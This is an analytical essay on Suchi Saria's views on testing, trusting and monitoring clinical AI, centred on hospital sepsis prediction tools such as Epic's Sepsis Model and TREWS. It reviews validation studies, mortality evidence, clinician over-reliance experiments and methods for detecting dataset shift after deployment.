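# Suchi Saria's views on regulating clinical AI and monitoring it after deployment

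## Suchi Saria and the failure of early hospital sepsis software

Suchi Saria is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, which sells hospitals software for spotting patients in danger. She works on clinical AI, meaning programs that read a patient's records and give doctors and nurses alerts, risk scores or advice. She has taken public positions on how hospitals should test these programs before trusting them, how their performance should be monitored afterwards, and what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, should ask of their makers. These positions grew largely out of her work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs.

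At Hopkins, Saria directs a machine learning and health care laboratory. She sits on the board of the Coalition for Health AI, a standards group, according to her National Academy of Medicine profile. In a lecture for the National Science Foundation (NSF), she said her sepsis work began in about 2013 and a first paper on detecting sepsis from electronic records followed in 2015. That work became the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, or TREWS. She launched Bayesian Health in 2018 to sell it and raised $15 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as MedCity News reported in *Johns Hopkins spinoff looking to build better risk prediction tools emerges with $15M* (2021).

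Saria cites her nephew's death from sepsis as a motive for her work. She told Scientific American, for its article *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* (2022), that nobody suspected sepsis until he was in the late stages of septic shock. Vibhuti Pathak, writing in India Weekly, dates the death to 2017, which would put it after the research began and a year before the company was founded. The date is a little uncertain, because a 2022 Undark article, which Smithsonian magazine reprinted as *Can This New A.I. Tool Help Detect Blood Poisoning?*, places the death "almost a decade ago".

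Saria has a large and direct commercial interest, since she runs a company that competes with the makers of the sepsis software she criticizes. The Undark article disclosed that she and Johns Hopkins are both entitled to a share of the revenue from TREWS. Cyrus Shariat, an intensive care doctor in California whom Undark interviewed, estimated that sales could reach billions of dollars. Saria answered that internal and external reviews had managed the conflict and that most of her co-authors had no stake. Her commercial interest has since grown. The FDA cleared the company's sepsis flag in April 2026, and in September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, would make an add-on payment for it.

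### Why sepsis is hard to catch

About 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and no single test detects it. Doctors diagnose it from the patient's history, an examination, laboratory results and their own impression. The early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing, also appear in many patients with other conditions. Older alert systems flagged anyone with two abnormal signs out of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. In Shariat's example, this rule can flag a patient with a broken arm, because pain speeds up the heart and breathing. But waiting for certainty before treating is also dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4 percent increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed.

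Evaluating a sepsis alert requires more than one measure. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. A hospital can trade one against the other by changing the score at which the alert fires. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also alerts staff about more patients who don't have it.

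The area under the curve, or AUC, measures the model across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

A tool with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alerts, because sepsis is rare. Saria puts it at 2 to 3 percent of patients and calls the search a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Among 1,000 patients, 30 of them septic, a tool that flags 80 percent of the septic patients and 10 percent of the others would flag 24 people correctly and 97 wrongly. Its positive predictive value would be 24/121, or 20 percent, meaning that four in five alerts would be false. Staff who get many false alerts learn to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. In the Undark article, one surgeon compared the situation to "a fire alarm going off all the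 time".

### The Michigan study

Epic Systems makes the health records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which computes a risk score from those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model had undergone little external validation, meaning testing on patients and hospitals other than those its makers had used, ideally by other people.

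Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan supplied one in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They took 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical center between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC came out at 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the septic ones. The rest is arithmetic:

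- Septic hospitalizations flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- Sensitivity: 843 / 2,552 = 33 percent
- Positive predictive value: 843 / 6,971 = 12 percent

So the model missed two septic patients in three, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. (Press accounts sometimes give the model an "88 percent false positive rate". That is the share of alerts that were wrong. The share of non-septic hospitalizations that set off an alert was 6,128 out of 35,903, or 17 percent.)

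In the University of Michigan's account, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons why Epic's figure and the hospital's differed so much. Epic had identified its septic patients by billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way is trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted.

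Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Kat Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It said each health system has to tune the thresholds for its own users, and that customers have "complete transparency" into the model. It also said that in live use the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

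The threshold argument is weaker than it sounds. Raising the threshold would have cut the false alerts, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was 33 percent even at the lower threshold. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are 7 percent of the 2,552, the same 7 percent that the researchers had offered as evidence of how little the model added. A hospital can fairly ask whether 183 rescues justify 6,971 alerts, and the answer depends on how much of a burden each alert puts on the staff.

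Epic's argument about definitions was stronger. Singh himself said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic also had a favorable result from the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland, which its director of nursing described to Healthcare IT News in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*. Researchers there randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the alert and reported faster antibiotics with it. This doesn't contradict the Michigan findings, because a model that sorts patients poorly can still speed up treatment if a pharmacist and a doctor respond to every flag, and the MetroHealth alert went to both.

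### A model that echoed its users

Singh's second point proved more important than it first seemed. In 2024 another Michigan team examined the Epic model's scores for 77,000 hospitalized adults, nearly 5 percent of whom had sepsis, to see how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it at different stages of care. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan titled its summary of the study *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

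The first version of the model used antibiotic orders among its predictors. A doctor orders antibiotics because she already suspects infection, and the order then raises the score, so the score can be quite accurate but of almost no use to her. When cases that clinicians had already recognized were excluded in the same study, the model had a positive predictive value of 5 percent and missed 80 percent of high-risk cases, according to CHEST Physician.

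Performance also depended on the hospital. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared nine hospitals over more than 800,000 patient encounters and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. According to the University of Michigan's report, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, this is probably because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in people who are already very sick. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

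Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) attributes this figure to workload as well as to the model.

### Saria's diagnosis

In the NSF lecture, Saria described four kinds of weakness in existing tools. They use few inputs, because their designers think of them as diagnostic tests that need a small, controlled set of measurements. The examples they learn from, marked "sepsis" or "not sepsis", are poorly labeled. An expert can take 30 minutes to review one chart, so developers who want many examples fall back on billing codes, which are noisy. The tools also rely on off-the-shelf learning methods that ignore the peculiarities of hospital data, and most of them don't adapt once they are in use.

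Saria gave rough estimates from her own group's comparisons. At a sensitivity of 80 to 90 percent, richer inputs alone improved the false alarm rate by 20 to 30 percent. Better labels alone raised positive predictive value by 40 to 70 percent, and the two together raised it by 200 to 300 percent. These are relative gains, so a 200 percent rise would take a value of 5 percent to 15 percent. They also come from a researcher who sells the improved product. Still, the largest gain in positive predictive value she reported from a single change came from better labels, and Singh had independently named billing codes as the first fault in Epic's model.

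Her main example on learning methods was missing data. A nurse or doctor usually has a reason for taking or skipping a measurement, so gaps in a record aren't random, though developers often assume they are. Saria's group builds models that carry the uncertainty from each missing value through to the final prediction and can wait for more data before alerting. The 2024 study shows a risk in learning from which tests are ordered. The decision to order a test partly reflects the doctor's suspicion, so a model that uses it can end up repeating that suspicion. Saria is aware of the general problem. She described how models that relied on ordering habits became unreliable when a Medicare policy changed how hospitals ordered sepsis tests. Her remedy is to build in assumptions about cause and effect so that the model doesn't depend on such habits. Checking whether that works for a given product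 requires scoring it only on data from before the first order.

Across her interviews, Saria also criticizes developers who stop at laboratory metrics. She considers a strong result on old records only a starting point, according to the paraphrase in NEJM AI's podcast summary, *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* (2026). She told MedCity News that a model can be useless in practice in two ways. It can alert the clinician after the patient has already been treated, which "isn't very productive," or it can raise so many false alerts that busy staff have no time for them.

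All of this closely fits the first Epic model, but Saria doesn't say so. She names no company in these passages of the lecture, and she doesn't identify the sepsis algorithm she describes, which was in use at many hospitals and set off a flood of alerts during COVID-19. Her quoted remarks in MedCity News, Scientific American and Undark don't mention Epic either. The comments on Epic's model in those articles come from the MedCity reporter or, in Undark, from David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

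### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that changed several things critics had complained about. The company trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both signs of infection and organ dysfunction, instead of on billing codes. It also replaced the old regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision rules. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still ran the original.

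Those adoption figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), whose *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* is the largest independent test so far. Wong also led the 2021 study. They ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so its performance no longer depended much on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

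Other tests found broadly similar performance per hospital stay. Danielle Currey and Yasir Tarabichi's 2025 study of 35,076 emergency department visits found an AUC of 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently across the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned version at the nearby Tufts hospitals.

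| Test of version 2 | Patient stays or visits | AUC per stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% | 0.75–0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues (Sepsis-3) | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 0.62 |

The last column needs explaining. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A per-stay analysis keeps one score for each patient, typically the highest, and tests whether the model ever flagged the patient in time. A per-score analysis tests whether sepsis followed each score within the next several hours, which is closer to what a nurse looking at an alert wants to know. Using a per-score analysis, Tuttle and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found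 3 to 5 percent with a 12-hour window. Local training and differences in method probably both contribute to the gap between 0.62 at Tufts and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. The Tufts team compared patients hour by hour and started two hours after admission, when many of the easier cases were already apparent.

Even the per-stay figures make the model look somewhat better than it is. In more than two-thirds of the visits in the Mass General Brigham data, the patient went home from the emergency department, and such patients are easy to score as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the same definition was 0.75. The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions to the same scores and got overall AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94, which supports Epic's earlier complaint.

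The University of Michigan took part in the four-system test, so its results can be roughly compared with those from 2021. The new version caught 60 percent of septic patients there, up from 33 percent, while still flagging about 17 percent of patients without sepsis. Positive predictive value rose only from 12 to 13 percent. The two studies used different definitions, and the later one excluded the 30 percent of septic patients at Michigan who met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and before a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. If those patients are counted as missed, sensitivity falls to about 42 percent.

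Local tuning, Epic's main defense in 2021, now looks necessary. The score threshold that caught 60 percent of septic patients was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's threshold could miss septic patients or raise too many false alarms. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation, and note that many install such tools without doing so. They also advise silencing repeat alerts for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced them for eight hours, the per-score AUC dropped to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms blocked later, correct ones.

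These results offer mixed support for Saria's diagnosis. Better labels and local retraining coincided with a large improvement, as she would have predicted, but Epic changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Her case against off-the-shelf learning methods looks weaker, since the new model uses gradient-boosted trees, a standard off-the-shelf method. Wong and colleagues observe that the model's overall performance is generally lower than that reported for TREWS and two other research-built systems, but the TREWS figures come from Saria's own team and from different patients. None of these tests of version 2 was designed to show whether the alerts reduced deaths.

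## What evidence should earn clinicians' trust

Saria's own team looked at deaths. In the National Science Foundation lecture, she said her group started from the care that patients already get and asked what a better tool would change, such as how early staff detect sepsis or how much time they lose to false alarms. The group worked out what to measure in the model only after that. Sepsis has no clean gold standard to test against, so in her view developers eventually have to put a tool into real use and see what happens.

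She made the same point to a MedCity News reporter in *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026): "If you can't change clinician action, then you're not going to drive outcomes." According to NEJM AI's podcast summary, she thinks that after a good result on old records, a tool still needs validation on new patients, a place in the daily workflow, adoption by physicians, monitoring and a way to pay for it all.

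### Why clinicians believe an alert

Saria says that clinicians' trust depends first on accuracy, because they won't use a tool that alerts too late or too often. They are also less likely to trust a tool that contradicts their understanding of how a disease works. Their trust also depends on how the tool is delivered, including how easy it is to use and whether it presents information in terms clinicians use. Asked how she had won physicians over, Saria said there were "like 15 or 16 hills" to climb rather than one.

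Saria distinguishes intelligibility from interpretability. A model is interpretable if people can see how its inner workings produce a result. It is intelligible if a clinician can understand what the output means and reason with it. She believes clinicians care a lot about intelligibility and not much about interpretability. Clinicians often told her, as an example, that they don't need to know how every part of an fMRI machine works. They also don't know which neurons are firing in a colleague whose diagnosis they trust, but they understand how the colleague thinks and can use the advice in their own reasoning.

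A doctor can ask a colleague to explain, but not a scanner, which she trusts because other people have tested it. The scanner comparison therefore supports trusting AI only if somebody has tested the AI equally well.

The main evidence for Saria's view comes from her own group. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. None of them fully understood the machine learning. Some wrongly thought that TREWS checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert did. They said that knowing the system's logic in a particular case wouldn't change their decision. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues endorse it and reading about its validation. One emergency physician wanted to know whether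 the patients in the validation study resembled his or her own.

Other research gives explanation a bigger role. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The 2025 review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* covers ten studies on the subject, many of which found that physicians trust a system more when it can explain itself. Kathleen Blake, an adviser to the American Medical Association, even applied this to TREWS, telling Smith in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that the researchers attributed its adoption to showing users which factors had triggered an alert.

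TREWS did show users this information, on a page that listed the measurements in the model and starred the most influential ones. But the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed had little time to explore such features. The disagreement is also partly about words. One physician in the review liked that an app "explained reasoning behind its choices", which is close to what Saria calls intelligibility. The interviews support Saria's view on the stricter question of whether clinicians need to see the model's calculations, but they come from a single hospital where the tool was already popular and its developers were available to answer questions and adjust it.

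In the interviews, physicians also said they wanted to check an alert against the patient in front of them, which they couldn't do if it came before any visible symptom. After early feedback from staff, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This probably helped clinicians trust it, but it also reduced the early warning that is the main reason to have such a tool.

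### What the TREWS studies found

Saria said in the lecture that TREWS ran silently before it affected anyone's care. Among patients who developed sepsis and later died in the hospital, she said, it identified sepsis an average of 5.7 hours earlier than physicians did.

In two papers published in Nature Medicine in 2022, her group followed the system in use at five hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia, three of them community hospitals and two academic. Over two years TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and issued 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues summarize the response:

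- Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts, and for 73 percent within three hours.
- They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated.
- The system's sensitivity was 82 percent. (Smith gives the total as 9,805 sepsis cases, which researchers identified afterwards.)

Saria calls the 89 percent "adoption" and compares it with about 10 percent for typical alerts. Her group's paper gives a range of 6 to 45 percent for other systems, so TREWS did much better by either comparison. But the 89 percent includes every alert that somebody answered, even if clinicians dismissed it or answered it many hours later.

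The 38 percent is also not the positive predictive value, because the clinicians who confirmed sepsis had already seen the alert, which may have swayed them, and because the figure leaves out alerts that nobody evaluated. Dividing 82 percent of the 9,805 cases, about 8,040, by all 31,591 alerts gives a rough estimate of 25 percent, if each alert belonged to a different hospital stay. This is still a good result. When the Mass General Brigham hospitals tested the second version of Epic's model, it had a positive predictive value of 11 percent at the same sensitivity, although the patients and the definition of sepsis were different.

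The study of deaths, led by Roy Adams of Johns Hopkins, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. Adams and his co-authors compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. They adjusted for how the patients presented and how severely ill they were. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 percent. These figures imply mortality of about 14.3 percent with prompt confirmation and 17.6 percent without it, or one fewer death for every 30 patients. Among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, with a wide interval of 0.8 to 8.3. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure, shorter stays and a first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner.

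Every patient in the comparison had TREWS, and the groups differed in how quickly somebody responded, so the study can't directly measure how many lives a hospital saves by installing the system. Saria goes further than the data support when she describes the result as a nearly 20 percent reduction in mortality, as does Scientific American's headline, which credited the reduction to the algorithm.

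It is also uncertain how much the quick response itself helped, because nobody randomly assigned patients to quick or slow responses. Suppose a doctor already suspects sepsis when the alert arrives. She confirms it at once and treats the patient, who recovers. This counts in the study as a success for prompt confirmation, even though she learned nothing new from the alert. Staffing may also confound the results. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* pointed out that an alert may sit for more than three hours because the care team is small or overwhelmed, which is bad for the patient with or without TREWS. Adams told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. Still, adjusting for how sick a patient is doesn't account for how busy or alert the doctor is.

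The bias could also make the study understate the benefit, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look worst and the records don't fully capture how bad they look. A 2026 review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, treats the result as clinically relevant but possibly confounded, which seems right.

### Pragmatic trials and randomized ones

Saria argues generally for accepting evidence of this kind. She said in the lecture that conventional randomized trials are "ridiculously expensive" and that this keeps new ideas out of medicine. Now that hospitals keep electronic records, researchers can build a tool into the records system and run a "pragmatic" trial, which studies the tool in ordinary care. Saria also wants to use the wide variation in how clinicians practice to design trials that need fewer patients and cost far less. She called the TREWS work one of the biggest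 practical trials of AI in medicine.

The weak point is the reliance on natural variation. Doctors who respond quickly to alerts may differ from slower ones in other ways that help patients, which is the problem with the TREWS mortality result. Researchers running pragmatic trials can avoid this problem by randomizing within ordinary care, as MetroHealth did with Epic's alert in its emergency department. A hospital group introducing a tool one site at a time can also choose the order at random and compare the sites that have the tool with those still waiting.

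By the standard formula, a randomized trial of TREWS would need about 1,900 septic patients in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 17.6 to 14.3 percent. The five hospitals saw 9,805 septic patients in two years. But installing the alert probably reduces mortality by less than the gap between quick and slow responses, since some doctors would have acted quickly without it. If the true effect were half as large, the trial would need about 16,000 septic patients in total, and more if it randomized whole wards or hospitals. So Saria is right that the cost is serious, but it is an argument for larger and simpler randomized trials at least as much as for doing without randomization.

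Such trials are rare in this field. Of the 11 studies in a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened once a tool was in use. One was the TREWS cohort study, and another compared results before and after a hospital switched on an alert. The third, at a single center in Thailand, was a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns groups of patients instead of individuals. In that trial, 68 percent of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but the trial did not test TREWS.

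According to NEJM AI's summary, Saria hopes software will become a third kind of medicine alongside drugs and devices. Doctors normally expect a randomized comparison before believing that a new drug saves lives.

Results from other hospitals would also help. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, quote David Bates and Ania Syrowatka of Harvard Medical School, who argue that tools like TREWS will bring large benefits only if very diverse health systems can implement them. Many hospitals already struggle with their tools and can't easily work with a large number of vendors.

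### MemorialCare's figures

MemorialCare, a Bayesian Health customer, has reported its own results. James Leo, chief medical officer of its Physician Society, told MedCity News in May 2026 that when providers engage with the flag, "we're seeing a 3.6% absolute mortality reduction". That is a drop of 3.6 percentage points, close to the 3.3 points in the TREWS study. Leo also said that time to antibiotics halves when providers engage within the first hour, that adoption in the emergency department is 90 percent, and that the tool is more than twice as sensitive as its predecessor.

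The article doesn't give the number of patients, the time period or the comparison behind the 3.6-point figure, and it mentions no adjustment for how sick the patients were. If Leo was comparing flags that providers engaged with and flags they ignored, all the doubts about the TREWS study apply. In addition, with 90 percent adoption, the comparison group in the emergency department would be the remaining tenth, who may be unusual patients or may have arrived on unusually bad shifts. If he was comparing mortality before and after the launch, other changes MemorialCare made at the same time may have contributed to the difference. Leo described the project as a chance for staff to rethink how they identify and treat sepsis, with new workflows that clinicians approved before the launch.

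Saria would probably reply that the workflow is part of the intervention. MedCity News' *7 AI Pitfalls That Hospitals Should Avoid* reported in 2023 that she told hospitals to involve their staff as early as possible, and the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to designing it with clinicians. That position is reasonable, but it means another hospital can't expect the same result from the software alone. MemorialCare's figure is encouraging, but it comes from a satisfied customer and adds little to the evidence that the tool saves lives.

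### Trusting AI when it is wrong

Clinicians can also trust a tool too much. When someone at the lecture asked about the most important danger of AI for patients, Saria said "the most likely negative impact" is over-reliance when the AI is incorrect. Several clinicians in the TREWS interviews shared this worry. One had already seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and stop assessing the patient.

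*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024) describes a randomized experiment that Saria helped run on this problem. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. The researchers randomized which cases came with wrong advice and which of two types of explanation each physician saw. Local explanations drew a box around the suspicious part of the image, while global explanations showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

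| Physicians' diagnostic accuracy | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box clearly helped when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply under both types of explanation, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made alone. But the same eight X-rays appeared with both right and wrong advice, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the drop of about 60 points.

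The researchers also measured what they call "simple trust", which is roughly how closely a physician's diagnosis agreed with the AI's advice, divided by the time the physician spent considering that advice. A physician who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who fully agrees after 20. Local explanations raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong.

The experiment complicates Saria's account of intelligibility. In the lecture, she recommended explanations such as a box around the problem because clinicians can easily reason with them. But the box also led physicians to accept wrong advice faster. Saria saw particular promise in using such explanations to help non-specialists do work that now requires a specialist. Yet the non-radiologists in the experiment saw less difference in usefulness between right and wrong advice than the radiologists did, which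 suggests they were less able to notice when the AI was wrong.

Other experiments confirm that the form of an explanation matters. Half of the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's survey trusted false AI diagnoses across all explanation types tested. In a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues, radiology advice from a language model worked best with step-by-step reasoning. According to the trade summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format.

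High adoption therefore can't show by itself that clinicians trust a tool to the right degree. Clinicians did not confirm 62 percent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, which is somewhat reassuring because it means they were not accepting every alert. Determining whether they rejected the right ones would require checking the rejected alerts against an independent diagnosis.

Saria proposes showing clinicians how confident the AI is, so that they rely on it less when it is unsure. The X-ray experiment displayed a confidence level, but the researchers had set it at random, so a high number did not mean the advice was more likely to be right. Her proposal still needs to be tested with confidence levels that track the AI's actual accuracy.

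## Monitoring clinical AI after deployment

A clinical model can become less accurate after a hospital installs it, even if its code stays the same, because patients, clinicians' habits and the equipment they use change. In the National Science Foundation lecture, Saria said that medicine had long used software to support decisions but had paid little attention to this possibility.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, defines dataset shift as a mismatch between the data a system was developed on and the data it is used on, which makes the system underperform. It gives hospitals a checklist of 14 questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behavior. Saria is the last of its eight authors, who also include Karandeep Singh, of the Michigan study of Epic's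 model. She dates the letter to 2020 in the lecture, but the journal published it on July 15, 2021.

### How an unchanged model goes wrong

A sepsis model estimates P(y | x), the probability of sepsis (y) given the measurements in a patient's record (x). The mix of patients, P(x), can change, for instance when a city hospital takes over rural clinics. The model's estimates may still be right for each kind of patient, but it is now used more often on the kinds for which it had the least training data. The relationship P(y | x) can also change, and then the estimates are wrong even for patients like those in the training data.

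COVID-19 gave many patients the fever and fast breathing that had previously pointed to bacterial sepsis. In the lecture, Saria said that a sepsis algorithm, which she did not name, started "firing all over the place". Finlayson and colleagues describe a matching case in their letter and name the product: the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Saria signed the letter as a representative of Bayesian Health, a competitor of Epic, but the hospital's own AI committee, which one of her co-authors chairs, made the decision to switch off the model.

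Her Medicare example concerns a change in doctors' behavior. In about 2016 and 2017, Medicare began requiring hospitals to show that they were running certain sepsis tests, so doctors ordered the tests more often and at different times. An order might now mean only that the hospital was following the rules, and a model that still treated it as a sign that the doctor suspected sepsis would overestimate the risk. Models can depend heavily on when tests are ordered. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a study in which, for up to 86 percent of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result.

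Saria's third example is an imaging model that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York examined. It had learned patterns from the local device instead of the disease, so it did well at one hospital but failed to generalize. The supplement describes a similar model for hip fractures that relied on the scanner's brand and model and on the date of the order. Its accuracy dropped significantly when researchers compared patients who matched on those details. Such a model can perform well at first and then lose accuracy when the hospital buys a new scanner.

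In another case from the supplement, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched data management systems, because the new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

### Training models to ignore unstable patterns

Saria's first defense comes before deployment, and its simplest version is to train a model on data from many hospitals, so that it has to rely on patterns that hold in all of them. She said this is easy to do, but that collecting the data is expensive in medicine and that the method offers no guarantee beyond the variation in the data. The supplement supports her, citing pneumonia models that were trained on pooled data from several hospitals and still failed at others with different rates of the disease.

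Her laboratory instead uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The researchers learn as much of the graph as they can from the data and fill in some of the rest from medical knowledge. They then remove the arrows for relationships they expect to change but keep the variables. Finally, they fit separate models to the remaining relationships and combine them. In the Medicare example, they might remove the link between a doctor's suspicion and the decision to order a test but keep the useful link between sepsis and the test result, which they would lose if they dropped the test altogether.

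According to Saria, this procedure guarantees that the resulting model's predictions don't depend on the relationships that the researchers marked as unstable. It also guarantees that if it fails to find such a model, none can be estimated from the available data, so the developers must relax their requirements. She added that the method works with any type of model and uses the data as efficiently as possible.

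These guarantees hold only if the graph is correct and the developers have anticipated the changes that actually occur. Developers in 2019 could hardly have anticipated COVID-19. Making a model stable can also make it less accurate. If the timing of a test order is often more informative than the result, a model that ignores timing will predict less well for as long as doctors' habits stay the same.

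In a related method, Saria's group trains models to estimate P(y | x, do(a)), a patient's risk if clinicians take a specified action a. An ordinary model instead predicts risk given the care that similar patients received in the past. If doctors have always treated patients with very low blood pressure aggressively, and most survived, the model may learn that low blood pressure isn't very dangerous. It would then badly underestimate their risk at a hospital that treats such patients more slowly. Saria's method assumes that the records capture why doctors chose one treatment over another, the same assumption that weakens the TREWS mortality study.

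### Detecting a change and correcting it

The second defense is to monitor the tool once it is in use. Hospitals can track a model's inputs without waiting to learn who had sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital committee watch for new devices, software updates and changes in the patient population, and look for statistical changes in the model's inputs and outputs. The committee can use a change in the inputs to decide where to look, but such a change doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

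They also want clinicians to report when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgment. This probably works well when a model produces many false alerts. It is less reliable when the model's performance declines gradually, since the physicians in the X-ray experiment that Saria helped run often followed wrong advice.

Saria's laboratory also works on measuring uncertainty, using a family of methods called conformal prediction. These methods use an existing model's output to produce a range or set of possible answers that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent. If the truth falls outside the range more often than expected, something has changed. The standard guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. In the lecture, Saria said her group had extended the guarantee to several kinds of distribution shift, including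 shifts that the model's own earlier predictions cause.

The simplest of these extensions covers covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. It can therefore fail in a case like COVID-19, where the same symptoms came to indicate a different illness. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it gives weak protection to those with a rare condition. If 3 percent of patients have sepsis, a method that predicted "no sepsis" for everyone would be right 97 percent of the time and miss every case. A useful guarantee for sepsis would have to hold separately for patients who have it.

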